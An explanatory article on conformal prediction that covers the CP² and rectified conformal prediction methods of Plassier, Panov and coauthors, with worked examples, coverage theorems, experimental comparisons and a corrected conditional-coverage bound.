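# Conformal prediction with approximate conditional validity: the work of Maxim Panov and coauthors

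## Coverage on average and coverage for each input

Conformal prediction turns a predictive model's output into a set of values that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses. For a model that predicts a number, this prediction set is usually an interval around the prediction. For a classifier, it is a list of labels. The user sets the miscoverage level α, the acceptable share of sets that miss the true answer, so α = 0.1 means a target coverage of 90%. The technique requires no assumptions about the model and only very weak ones about the data, so it is useful for neural networks and other systems that are hard to analyze directly. Vladimir Vovk and coauthors introduced it in 1999, and Papadopoulos and coauthors introduced split conformal prediction, a variant that needs less computation, in 2002.

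The coverage guarantee holds only on average over inputs. A method can reach 90% coverage overall while covering nearly every easy case and far fewer of the hard ones. Maxim Panov, of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), coauthored two papers on this problem. *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (2024) introduced a method called CP², and *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (2025) introduced rectified conformal prediction (RCP). Vincent Plassier is the first author of both papers, and Eric Moulines is the last author. Panov is the corresponding author of the RCP paper.

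Marginal coverage is the probability that the set contains the truth, averaged over all inputs. Conditional coverage is the same probability for one given input x. In May 2025, Panov (2025) presented the two conformal methods together at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, saying that they address the limits of traditional approaches "by targeting improved conditional coverage". A month later, in a talk there on RCP alone, Panov (2025) said the aim was to "improve conditional coverage while ensuring exact marginal coverage".

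### Split conformal prediction

Both methods build on the split variant, which the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes roughly as follows.

1. Divide the labelled data into two parts and fit the model f on the first.
2. Choose a conformity score V(x, y), a number that grows as y fits the model's prediction at x less well. In regression the usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
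3. Compute the score of each of the n examples in the second part, the calibration set, and sort the scores.
4. Take as threshold q the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input x, return every y with V(x, y) ≤ q. With the absolute error this is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold q is the 90th smallest score. With only eight examples, q would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, so by convention it is infinite and the set contains every possible value. A useful 90% set therefore needs at least nine examples. Plassier and colleagues write the same threshold as a quantile, the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. They put weight 1/(n+1) on each of the n calibration scores and the remaining 1/(n+1) on infinity, then take the (1−α)-quantile of this distribution.

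The guarantee assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite population. The model is fitted without the n calibration examples or the new example, so if no two of their n+1 scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1. The set contains the truth exactly when that rank is k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ or lower, which happens with probability k/(n+1). This probability is at least 1−α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise the coverage.

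The same argument explains the n+1 in the formula. With 100 calibration examples, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, because the new example also takes up a place in the ranking. The formula therefore uses the 91st, which gives 90.1%. The argument also explains why the calibration examples must stay out of training. A model tends to make smaller errors on data it was fitted to, so a threshold set from those errors would be too low.

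The argument does not depend on the quality of f. If the model is bad, its errors are large, and the sets grow to maintain coverage. The argument requires only that the data be exchangeable, which real data are not always. Plassier, Moulines and Panov had earlier worked on that separate problem in *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity* (2024), where several parties hold data with different distributions.

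The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new examples. A user has only one calibration set, and coverage with that set may be below 90%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true miss rate is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 13.9%, though Vovk notes that it is somewhat crude. More calibration data reduces this variation but not the variation in coverage between inputs.

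### What an average can hide

In symbols, marginal coverage requires P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−α, where C(X) is the prediction set at a random input X. Conditional coverage requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1−α for every x, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. The second implies the first. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower his or her blood pressure, in the form of a range that should be right 95% of the time. Marginal coverage allows the ranges to be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that older patients make up for it. (The arithmetic limits this extreme case to groups of at most 5% of patients, but a group of 20% could still have coverage of 75%.)

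A simple example shows how the ordinary method produces such a gap. Suppose that half of all inputs are easy, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and the other half are hard, with standard deviation 3. The model predicts the mean correctly everywhere, the score is the absolute error, and the target is 90%. Given plenty of calibration data, split conformal prediction extends every interval about 3.85 on either side of the prediction, which is the 90% quantile of the pooled absolute errors. Coverage is then about 99.99% in the easy half but only 80% in the hard half, where 3.85 is just 1.28 standard deviations. The average is 90%, as the theorem requires, but nearly all the misses are in the hard half.

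Thresholds of 1.645 for the easy half and 4.935 for the hard half, each equal to 1.645 standard deviations, give 90% coverage in both halves. In this example they also reduce the average interval length from 7.7 with the single threshold to 6.58.

Statisticians call this situation, in which the spread of the output changes with the input, heteroscedasticity. When the groups are few and known in advance, one can run the calibration step separately in each group. The rank argument then holds within each group, but each needs enough calibration examples. More generally, a threshold equal to the (1−α)-quantile of the score at each x would give conditional coverage everywhere. But that quantile is unknown, and when inputs vary continuously, the calibration set will almost surely contain no other example with exactly the same x from which to estimate it.

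### Why exact conditional coverage is out of reach

Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that this difficulty is fundamental, and Vovk proved a version that also covers classification. Their results apply to any procedure, conformal or not, that guarantees conditional coverage of at least 1−α from a finite sample, for every possible distribution of the data. They concern inputs that are not atoms (single values of x with positive probability). Vovk showed that at almost every such input, the prediction set for a numerical output has infinite length with probability at least 1−α. In classification, the set includes each label, however implausible, with probability at least 1−α, so with ten labels and α = 0.1 it contains at least nine labels on average.

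The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with any distribution P under which the input x has probability zero, and any output y. A second distribution P′ produces a draw from P with probability 1−ε and the fixed pair (x, y) with probability ε. Under P′, x has positive probability, and whenever it occurs the output is y. A procedure with conditional coverage for every distribution has it for P′, so when it is trained on data from P′, its set at x must contain y with probability at least 1−α. A sample of n draws from P′ includes the fixed pair with probability at most nε, and otherwise it is a sample from P. On data from P, the set at x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1−α−nε. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, that probability is at least 1−α, and because y was arbitrary, the same bound holds for every output.

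The theorem holds even when P is well-behaved, so a procedure that guarantees coverage for each input cannot give narrow sets on well-behaved data and wide ones only on strange data. The procedure cannot distinguish P from a P′ with a spike at x, so its sets must allow for the spike. The best it can do is essentially to ignore the data and return all possible outputs with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise.

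A natural retreat is to ask for less. Barber and colleagues considered coverage of at least 1−α in every subgroup of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population. There is a trivial way to get this, which is to run split conformal prediction at the stricter level 1−αδ. Even if all the misses fall into one subgroup of size δ, they are then at most a share α of it. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 this means 99.5% intervals in place of 95% ones. Barber and colleagues proved that when the inputs have no atoms, nothing does substantially better. The expected length of the set is at least the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of

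(1−α)/(1−cα) · L(1−cαδ),

where L(p) is the shortest average length that achieves marginal coverage p for someone who knows the true distribution. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1 everywhere, that person needs intervals of length 3.92 for 95% coverage at every input. A procedure that protects all subgroups of 10% without assumptions needs at least 5.61.

The reason is that "every subgroup" includes too many groups. When each input value occurs only once, any collection of examples can be defined by its inputs, including the collection of all examples with highly unusual outputs. A guarantee for every subgroup of a given size must therefore hold for that collection too.

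These theorems rule out a guarantee that is exact, free of assumptions and informative all at once. They still allow sets whose conditional coverage is close to the target when some estimate is good, which is why the CP² paper has the word "approximate" in its title. Lei and Wasserman constructed sets whose conditional coverage converges to the target as the sample grows, under smoothness conditions. CP² and RCP keep the marginal guarantee without smoothness conditions, and how close they come to the conditional guarantee depends on the quality of an estimate. For each input, CP² estimates the whole distribution of the output, while RCP estimates only a quantile of the score.

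Other researchers work around the obstacle by guaranteeing coverage in groups fixed in advance, or by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. The weighting is difficult when inputs have many dimensions. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) obtain exact coverage for any finite collection of groups, including overlapping ones, and for a chosen family of shifts in the distribution of inputs.

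### Worst-slab coverage

Exact guarantees are unavailable, so the case for a method depends partly on measuring its conditional coverage. This is difficult because a real dataset typically has one output for each input, which gives at most a single hit or miss at a given x. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, proposed a substitute called worst-slab coverage, which the experiments with RCP use. For a direction v in the input space, a slab is the region between two parallel planes perpendicular to v, that is, all x with a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage found in any slab that holds at least a share δ of the data, searching over many directions. Cauchois and colleagues drew 1,000 directions at random. Plassier and colleagues set δ = 0.2 in the RCP experiments, so each slab considered had to contain at least a fifth of the data.

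If the hard half of the earlier example lies at one end of some input variable, a slab of that size fits inside it. The single threshold of 3.85 then has worst-slab coverage of about 80%, and the two correct thresholds about 90%. On a finite test set, even perfect prediction sets score somewhat lower, because a search over thousands of slabs will find one that has more than its share of misses by chance. Choosing the slab on one part of the data and measuring its coverage on another removes this bias. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) presents this version alongside the original. Both versions detect only failures that line up along some direction, so they would miss hard cases scattered evenly among easy ones.

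## Scaling prediction sets with an estimated distribution

CP² starts from a model of the output's whole distribution at each input. It builds on probabilistic conformal prediction (PCP), which Zhendong Wang and coauthors introduced in 2023. PCP needs only a generative model, one that can produce random outputs for a given input. At each input, PCP draws M outputs from the model and puts a ball of the same radius around each. The prediction set is the union of these balls, which for a single numerical output is a union of intervals. The conformity score is the distance from the true output to the nearest sampled output, and ordinary split conformal prediction sets the radius from the calibration scores.

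This shape suits outputs that have several separate likely values. If a taxi passenger is probably going either to the airport or to the station, PCP can return two patches on the map, whereas a single ball covering both would also include the area between them. PCP also works without change when the output is a vector.

The drawback is that every input gets the same radius. The sets adapt somewhat, because the centers lie further apart where the output is less certain, but a radius that suits an average input is too large for predictable inputs and too small for unpredictable ones. Dheur, Fontana and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* that M balls of equal size have a limited total volume. At a sufficiently uncertain input, the balls may be unable to hold 90% of the probability, no matter where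 the centers fall. Plassier and colleagues also reported in their 2024 preprint that PCP got worse as the number of balls increased.

### A radius for each input

CP²-PCP, the main version of the new method, keeps the balls but uses a second sample from the model to give each input its own radius.

1. For each calibration example (x, y), draw M outputs from the fitted model at x. These are the centers.
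2. Compute λ, the distance from the true output y to the nearest center.
3. Draw a second sample from the model at x, and find τ, the smallest radius at which the balls contain at least a share 1−α of this sample.
4. Compute the ratio λ/τ for all n calibration examples, and let q be the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest.
5. For a new input, draw centers and a second sample, compute τ in the same way, and return the balls of radius τq around the centers.

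In an invented example with α = 0.1, the model produces the centers 1, 2 and 5 at one calibration input, and the true output is 4.1. The nearest center is 5, so λ = 0.9. The second sample has ten values, whose distances to the nearest center are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5. The smallest radius that covers nine of the ten is 0.6, so τ = 0.6 and the ratio λ/τ is 1.5. If the calibrated ratio q over all examples is 1.2, a new input with τ = 2 gets balls of radius 2.4, and one with τ = 0.5 gets balls of radius 0.6. PCP would use the same radius for both.

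The radius τ is an estimate from the model alone, and q is a correction factor that is the same for every input. If the model were exact, q would be close to 1. A value of 1.2 means that each ball's radius must be 20% larger than the model's estimate.

The same idea works without sampling. For an interval around a prediction f(x), τ is the half-width to which the model assigns probability 1−α, and the score becomes |y − f(x)|/τ. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard half, a correct model gives the two correct thresholds, τ = 1.645 and τ = 4.935, and the calibrated ratio q is about 1. If the model doubles both standard deviations, both values of τ double, q falls to about 0.5, and the intervals stay the same. If the model assumes the same spread everywhere, τ is constant and the method returns to the single threshold of 3.85. In this example, the model only needs to get the relative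 spread right, because calibration corrects the overall scale.

Plassier and colleagues formulate CP² for any family of nested sets that grow with a parameter. A second variant, CP²-HPD, uses regions of highest predictive density, the smallest regions that hold a given probability under the model. These regions can be smaller than unions of balls, but they require a model with an explicit density and are usually hard to compute. They tested this variant only on synthetic data. Plassier and colleagues also tried calibrating the difference λ − τ instead of the ratio, so that the radius at a new input is τ plus a constant. They call the ratio version CP²-PCP-L and the difference version CP²-PCP-D.

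### Coverage guarantees

The method keeps the marginal guarantee of split conformal prediction. Each ratio depends only on its own example and the random draws for that example, so the n+1 ratios are exchangeable and the rank argument applies to them. Theorem 3.1 of the paper therefore gives the same bounds, 1−α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) < 1−α + 1/(n+1). The upper bound again requires that no two ratios tie. Because the centers are random, two runs on the same input generally give different sets, and the probability averages over this randomness too.

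Conditional coverage does depend on the model. Theorem 3.2 measures the model's error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event:

d(P, Π) = sup |P(A) − Π(A)| over all events A.

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcomes in common. Write P_x for the true distribution of the output at x, Π_x for the model's estimate of it, and z for the sampled centers. Then

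P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x, Z = z) ≥ 1 − α − d(P_x, Π_x) − p(x, z).

The last term comes from calibration. Balls of radius τ have probability at least 1−α under the model, and hence at least 1−α−d(P_x, Π_x) under the true distribution. The method uses radius τq instead. If q is 1 or more, the balls are at least as large, so this bound still holds. If q is below 1, the smaller balls miss outputs whose ratio λ/τ is above q but at most 1, and p(x, z) is the probability of such an output.

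A user cannot compute this bound, because the distance depends on the unknown true distribution. The bound can also be very pessimistic, because total variation includes errors that calibration removes. If every standard deviation in the model is twice the true one in the example above, the distance is 0.32 at each input and p is about 0.10. The theorem then guarantees only 48% coverage, although the actual coverage is 90% in both halves.

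The calibration term must be bounded separately. It counts only misses, so its average over inputs is at most α. This bound alone is of little use because, with a perfect model and α = 0.1, it shows only that average coverage is at least 80%, while the marginal guarantee already gives 90%.

An appendix to the paper gives a sharper result. The average of p is at most 1/n + ε_n plus the average total variation distance, where

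ε_n = √(8α(1−α) ln n / n).

The derivation requires (ln n)/n to be no larger than α(1−α)/512. For α = 0.1, this means at least about 63,000 calibration examples, and ε_n is then a useful 0.011. With n = 1,000, the condition fails by a factor of almost 40, and applying the formula anyway gives an ε_n of 0.07, not much better than the trivial 0.1. The paper also bounds, for every n, the probability that coverage at a random input is off by more than a given amount. At n = 1,000, that bound exceeds 1 for any deviation below 28 percentage points, even with a perfect model.

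These figures reflect loose inequalities more than a real shortage of data. If the model is exact and the ratio has the same distribution at every input, coverage with 1,000 calibration examples has a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across calibration sets.

Theorem 3.3 describes what happens as the data grow. For independent examples and continuously distributed ratios,

|P(Y ∈ C(X) | X, Z) − (1−α)| = O_P(√(log n / n) + r_n).

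Here r_n is a bound on the average total variation distance that holds with probability approaching 1, and O_P means that, with high probability, the gap is at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The square root accounts for calibration and r_n for the model. If r_n goes to zero, conditional coverage approaches the target for most inputs. The theorem takes r_n as given, and whether it goes to zero depends on the model and the data.

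Both conditional theorems also assume that τ is computed exactly from the model, but CP²-PCP estimates it from a finite second sample. The bounds omit the resulting error. With a second sample of 50 and α = 0.1, balls of radius τ contain on average 88% of the model's probability, with a standard deviation of over four percentage points. The marginal guarantee still holds because the same procedure produces τ at every input.

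### Experiments with CP²

The synthetic experiment by Plassier and colleagues used one input variable and an output drawn from a mixture of four Gaussians, with 10,000 training and 1,000 calibration examples. The model was a mixture density network, a neural network that outputs the weights, means and variances of a Gaussian mixture. All the methods reached 90% marginal coverage. The conditional coverage of PCP, with 50 draws from the same network, varied between 85% and 95% across inputs, while that of CP²-HPD stayed close to 90%. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which estimates a lower and an upper quantile of the output and shifts both by a calibrated constant, did about as well as CP²-HPD on coverage, but its single intervals were larger than the CP²-HPD sets, which can have gaps between the Gaussians. The setup favored CP² because the network had four components, like the true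 distribution. CP²-HPD also differs from PCP in the shape of its sets, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of scaling the radius.

The tests on real data do isolate it, because CP²-PCP and PCP used the same network and the same kind of balls in them. Plassier and colleagues used nine datasets with a single output, including bike rentals, protein structure, comments on blogs and Facebook, medical surveys and temperature forecasts. They averaged results over 50 random splits of each dataset, with 2,000 calibration examples and up to 50 centers per input. Their main measure was worst-slab coverage, with slabs of at least a tenth of the data. On all nine datasets, PCP fell short of the 90% target on this measure, while CP²-PCP came close to it. CQR failed on the blog and temperature data, and its sets were clearly larger than those of CP²-PCP on the bike, protein and temperature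 data.

The strongest competitor was the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès. On the blog data and both Facebook datasets, its sets were about as large as those of CP²-PCP, but its conditional coverage was further from the target. On the medical surveys, the two methods had similar coverage, but CP²-PCP gave smaller sets. The competing method also needed about ten times as much computation as CP²-PCP for prediction.

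Another variant skipped calibration and used τ directly as the radius. It was the only method in the single-output comparison that missed the marginal coverage target. The network's estimates were therefore accurate enough to rank inputs by difficulty, but not to set the radius without calibration.

Plassier and colleagues then tested the methods on six datasets with several outputs, covering river flows, supply chains, indoor positioning and the running time of graphics processors, and raised the number of draws to 1,000. Methods designed for one output have to treat each coordinate separately at miscoverage level α/d, where d is the number of outputs, which made their marginal coverage too high. PCP had the right marginal coverage but fell well short on worst-slab coverage for both river datasets and one of the supply-chain datasets. CP²-PCP came very close to 90%. Comparing volumes in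 many dimensions is difficult, so they ranked the methods by the area of two-dimensional projections of their sets. CP² ranked better than its competitors on three datasets and about equal on the others.

### A larger comparison

Dheur and colleagues tested both CP² and a similar method of their own, C-PCP, in a separate code base. Their study is only partly independent because Victor Dheur and Souhaib Ben Taieb also coauthored the RCP paper. C-PCP uses the same two samples as CP²-PCP but replaces the ratio with a rank. Its score is the share of the second sample that lies no further from the nearest center than the true output does. In the invented example, nine of the ten distances are below 0.9, so the score is 0.9. Dheur and colleagues proved that C-PCP and CP²-PCP give identical sets when the model is exact and both the calibration set and the second sample are unlimited.

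Their main study covered 13 datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. It used 2,048 calibration examples, 100 centers and a second sample of 100, with a target coverage of 80%. The table shows results for five of the datasets, averaged over ten runs. The model was a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms simple random noise into outputs through an invertible function.

| Dataset (number of outputs) | Worst-slab coverage, PCP | Worst-slab coverage, C-PCP | Median volume, PCP | Median volume, C-PCP | Mean volume, PCP | Mean volume, C-PCP |
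|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, scm1d (16) | 0.516 | 0.751 | 0.698 | 0.216 | 57.3 | 148 million |
| Households (4) | 0.632 | 0.800 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 33.8 | 62.6 |
| House (2) | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.882 | 0.858 | 1.23 | 1.44 |
| Protein structure (2) | 0.628 | 0.798 | 0.343 | 0.302 | 0.396 | 1.41 |
| Taxi destinations (2) | 0.715 | 0.802 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.55 | 5.36 |

Adapting the radius improved worst-slab coverage on all five, though on the house data it remained seven points below the target. A typical set became smaller or stayed about the same size, but the mean volume rose because sets at uncertain inputs grew, and they grew enormously when the output had many dimensions. With 16 outputs, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 65,536. C-PCP also had better conditional coverage than PCP with two other kinds of model, a random forest and a Gaussian mixture, and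 in an experiment whose outputs were images with 3,072 dimensions. In the image experiment, worst-slab coverage was 0.825 for PCP and 0.880 for C-PCP, against a target of 0.90.

Drawing the second sample also takes time. Calibration and testing on the taxi data took 121 seconds with C-PCP and 60 with PCP. Methods that don't sample for each input were at least about 100 times faster than either.

In the direct comparison, C-PCP performed about as well as CP²-PCP-L, the version that calibrates the ratio. The difference version, CP²-PCP-D, had worse conditional coverage, a weakness that did not appear in the smaller study by Plassier and colleagues. With highest-density regions, the difference version did better than the ratio version. The score for these regions, the negative logarithm of the density, can be negative, but the ratio version assumes positive scores. Dheur and colleagues conclude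 that their rank-based score offers the same practical benefits without having to choose between a ratio and a difference.

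## Rectifying the score with an estimated quantile

CP² needs a model of the output's whole distribution at each input, while rectified conformal prediction (RCP) needs only an estimate of the (1−α)-quantile of a conformity score, which can be any score. The score is a single number even when the output has 16 coordinates, so RCP can start from a model that predicts only the mean of each coordinate. If the score is the largest error over the coordinates, the prediction sets are boxes whose size changes with the input.

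Using the estimated quantile directly as the threshold at each input would not guarantee even marginal coverage. In the example with an easy and a hard half, suppose the estimate is correct in the easy half, at 1.645, but too low in the hard half, at 4.0 instead of 4.935. Intervals with these half-widths cover 90% of the easy cases and about 82% of the hard ones, or 86% overall. RCP therefore uses the estimate to transform the score and then calibrates the transformed score in the usual way.

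### The algorithm

1. Fit the predictive model on the training data and choose a score V. Split the remaining labelled examples into two parts, with m and n examples.
2. Compute the scores of the m examples and fit a function τ̂(x) that estimates the (1−α)-quantile of the score at x.
3. Compute the rectified score of each of the n examples, either V(x, y)/τ̂(x) or V(x, y) − τ̂(x).
4. Let q be the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest rectified score.
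5. For a new input x, return every y whose rectified score is at most q. With division, this means V(x, y) ≤ q·τ̂(x), and with subtraction, V(x, y) ≤ τ̂(x) + q.

If τ̂ is exact, the (1−α)-quantile of the rectified score is 1 at every input after division and 0 at every input after subtraction. A single threshold then works for all inputs, so both halves of the example get 90% coverage.

With the faulty estimate of 4.0, division gives q ≈ 1.12. The half-widths become about 1.84 and 4.49, and coverage is 93.5% in the easy half and 86.5% in the hard half. Average coverage is back at 90%, but the correction widens the intervals in both halves, although only one estimate was wrong. Coverage in the hard half is still higher than the 80% from ordinary split conformal prediction. Subtraction adds about 0.32 to both half-widths and gives coverage of 95% and 85%.

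Division and subtraction correct different errors. If τ̂ is twice the true quantile everywhere, division removes the error, while subtraction leaves coverage of about 81% in the easy half and 99% in the hard half. If τ̂ is too low by the same amount everywhere, subtraction removes the error and division does not.

The second split leaves fewer examples for the final calibration, since m of them are used to fit τ̂. Plassier and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this split. They divide the training data into K parts, score each part with a model trained on the others, and fit τ̂ to all these scores. This leaves the whole calibration set for the last step but requires training K additional models.

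### Estimating the quantile

Ordinary regression minimizes squared error and so estimates a mean. To estimate a quantile, RCP minimizes the pinball loss. For a score v and a proposed quantile t, the loss is

ρ(v − t) = (1−α)(v − t) if v > t, and α(t − v) otherwise.

For α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 per unit when t is below the score and 0.1 per unit when t is above it. Raising t slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for each score above t and increases it by 0.1 per unit for each score below. The two effects balance when 90% of the scores lie below t, which makes t the 90% quantile. To obtain a function of x, one minimizes the average loss over the m examples within a class of functions, such as linear functions or neural networks, possibly with a penalty for complexity.

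Local quantile regression instead chooses, at each input x, the number t that minimizes a weighted sum of pinball losses, with larger weights for examples closer to x. The result is a weighted quantile of the nearby scores. A parameter called the bandwidth determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. A small bandwidth leaves few examples to estimate from, and a large one mixes in inputs whose scores have a different distribution.

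Long before RCP, researchers divided scores by an estimate of each input's difficulty, usually obtained from a least-squares fit to the size of the errors. Plassier and colleagues argue for dividing by the quantile because the quantile of the rescaled scores has to be equal across inputs. Suppose that the errors are normal at half of the inputs and Laplace, with heavier tails but the same mean absolute error, at the other half. Dividing by the mean absolute error then rescales all scores equally, so a single threshold with 90% average coverage still covers about 91.5% of the normal cases and 88.5% of the Laplace cases. Dividing by each half's 90% quantile gives 90% coverage in both.

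The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès also applies quantile regression to the scores, but its coverage guarantee comes from the regression itself, and it requires solving a new optimization problem for each test input. RCP fits τ̂ once and gets its guarantee from the ordinary calibration step.

### Other transformations, and when division fails

Division and subtraction are special cases of a more general method. The method uses functions f_t(v) that increase in v for each value of the parameter t. For some fixed number φ, f_t(φ) must also increase continuously with t and take every value the score V can have. At each input x, the method sets t so that f_t(φ) equals the estimated (1−α)-quantile of the score, and the rectified score is f_t⁻¹(V). If the estimate is exact, the rectified score has its (1−α)-quantile at φ for every x. Division corresponds to f_t(v) = tv with φ = 1, and subtraction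 to f_t(v) = t + v with φ = 0.

Plassier and colleagues also tried exp(t + v) and exp(tv). In principle, the first gives the same sets as dividing V by its estimated quantile, because its rectified score is the logarithm of that ratio and so puts outputs in the same order. The second divides the logarithm of the score by the logarithm of its quantile, so it requires scores above 1, which adding a constant to a nonnegative score can ensure.

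Dividing the score by the estimated quantile requires positive scores, as the ratio version of CP² does, whereas subtracting the quantile does not. The negative logarithm of the model's density is negative wherever the density exceeds 1. Suppose that τ̂(x) = −0.5 at some input. An output that fits well, with score −2, gets the ratio 4, while one that fits badly, with score 3, gets −6. With q near 1, the prediction set contains the bad output and omits the good one. Marginal coverage still holds, since the rank argument works for any function of x and y, but conditional coverage gets worse, as Plassier and colleagues found in their tests with this score.

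### The marginal guarantee

Because τ̂ is fitted on examples that the final calibration does not use, the rectified score is an ordinary conformity score. The usual marginal guarantee therefore holds however bad τ̂ is. Coverage is at least 1−α and, if the scores have no ties, less than 1−α + 1/(n+1). Here n is the number of calibration examples, so splitting 2,048 examples equally between fitting τ̂ and calibration gives n = 1,024.

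### The 2025 bound on conditional coverage

Conditional coverage depends on two errors. One is the error in the quantile, which the paper measures in units of coverage:

ε(x) = P(V ≤ estimated quantile at x | X = x) − (1−α).

In the example with the estimate of 4.0, ε is 0 in the easy half and −0.082 in the hard half. The other error comes from calibration, where q depends on a random sample of n scores and so can be somewhat too high or too low.

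At ICML 2025, Plassier and colleagues presented a theorem in which the calibration error was negligible. It stated that

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α + ε(x) − αL·[F(φ)]^(n+1).

Here F is the cumulative distribution function of the rectified score over all inputs, so F(φ) is the share of examples with a rectified score of at most φ. With good quantile estimates, this share is close to 1−α. If a change in the threshold alters overall coverage by one percentage point, it alters coverage at any single input by at most L points. For α = 0.1 and n = 1,024, 0.9^1025 is about 10⁻⁴⁷, so the last term would be negligible for any realistic L.

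The proof contained an error, a missing boundary term in an integration by parts. It required the average shortfall of the threshold, which reduces to the average of max(β − U, 0), where U is the k-th smallest of n independent random numbers uniform between 0 and 1. The 2025 lemma gave this average as β^(n+1)·(1 − k/(n+1)). For n = 2, k = 1 and β = 1/2, this formula gives 1/12, but the correct value is 5/24.

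The formula is correct when k = n, which makes U the largest of the numbers. U then falls below β only if all the numbers do, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially. But for α = 0.1 the conformal threshold is close to the 90th percentile of the calibration scores. It falls below its target about half the time, typically by order 1/√n.

### The counterexample

In a later revision of the paper, Plassier and colleagues replaced the theorem and gave an example in which the old bound fails even though the quantile is exact. There are two equally likely inputs, 0 and 1, and the rectified scores lie between 0 and 1. Their cumulative distribution functions are

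- g₀(u) = u − h(u)/2 at input 0,
- g₁(u) = u + h(u)/2 at input 1,

where h(u) is the smallest of u, |u − 1/2| and 1 − u. The average of the two functions is u, so the pooled scores are uniform. Because h(1/2) = 0, both inputs have median 1/2. With α = 1/2 the median is the quantile that matters, so rectification has done its job and ε is zero at both inputs.

Now take n = 3. The threshold is the second smallest of three scores, which has density 6u(1−u) and mean 1/2. Coverage at input 0 is the average of g₀ over this density. The average of h is 17/128, so coverage is 1/2 − 17/256 = 111/256, or 43.4%. The steepest slope of either function is 3/2, which gives L = 3/2. The 2025 theorem would guarantee at least

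1/2 − (1/2)·(3/2)·(1/2)⁴ = 116/256,

or 45.3%, which is more than the actual coverage. Input 1 has coverage of 145/256, so the average is exactly 50%, as the marginal guarantee requires.

The cause is the change in the slope of g₀, which is 3/2 just below the median and 1/2 just above it. A threshold that is slightly too low therefore lowers coverage at input 0 three times as much as an equally large error in the other direction raises it. The threshold is too low as often as it is too high, but the effects on coverage do not cancel. The example works because RCP makes one quantile of the score equal across inputs but lets the rest of the distribution differ.

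More data reduces this gap only slowly. For the same two inputs and any odd n, the revision shows that the shortfall at input 0 is of order n^(−1/2). With n = 1,023 it is still about 0.6 percentage points, whereas the old theorem would have allowed almost none.

### The replacement

The new theorem bounds the error on both sides:

|P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) − (1−α) − ε(x)| ≤ L·(|β − μ| + 1/(4√(n+2))).

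The probability is averaged over calibration sets, with τ̂ held fixed. As before, L is the sensitivity constant and ε(x) is the quantile error at x. The other symbols are defined below.

- β = F(φ) is the overall coverage that the estimated quantiles would give without calibration. It differs from 1−α by the average of ε over all inputs.
- μ = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) is the overall coverage after calibration, which lies between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1).

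The term |β − μ| is thus the size of the correction that calibration has to make. The last term accounts for the random variation of the threshold. For n = 1,024, it contributes about 0.8 percentage points times L.

In the two-group example with the estimate of 4.0, β is 0.859 and μ is 0.900. The constant L is 2, since neither half can gain or lose more than twice the change in the average. With n = 1,024, the theorem bounds coverage in the hard half between about 72% and 92%. The actual coverage is 86.5%. With exact quantiles, the rectified errors have the same distribution in both halves, L is 1, and the bound is within a percentage point of the target.

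In practice L is unknown, because it depends on the true distribution of the scores at each input. For a group that makes up a share s of the population, L is at most 1/s, but it has no such limit when the inputs are continuous. The theorem therefore describes how the error behaves but does not give the user a number to report.

The revision also contains a bound on the average error that does not involve L. Let c(x) be the coverage at x for one particular calibration set. Then, averaged over inputs and calibration sets,

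E|c(X) − (1−α)| ≤ 2E|ε(X)| + 1/(n+1) + 1/(2√(n+2)).

L drops out because a higher threshold raises coverage at every input or leaves it unchanged, and a lower one does the reverse. The average size of the changes therefore equals the change in overall coverage. For n = 1,024, the last two terms add up to 1.7 percentage points. The corresponding result for CP² is useful only with tens of thousands of calibration examples.

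Chen and Li (2026) had already relied on the exponential rate in *Colorful Pinball*, a paper on improving the quantile estimate in RCP. They cited the rate as proved and used it to justify ignoring the calibration error once the final calibration set has a few hundred examples. With n = 300, the random term in the new bound is 1.4 percentage points times L. Their main conclusion probably still holds, because they study the squared coverage error, and a gap of order n^(−1/2) adds only a term of order 1/n to it as long as L is bounded.

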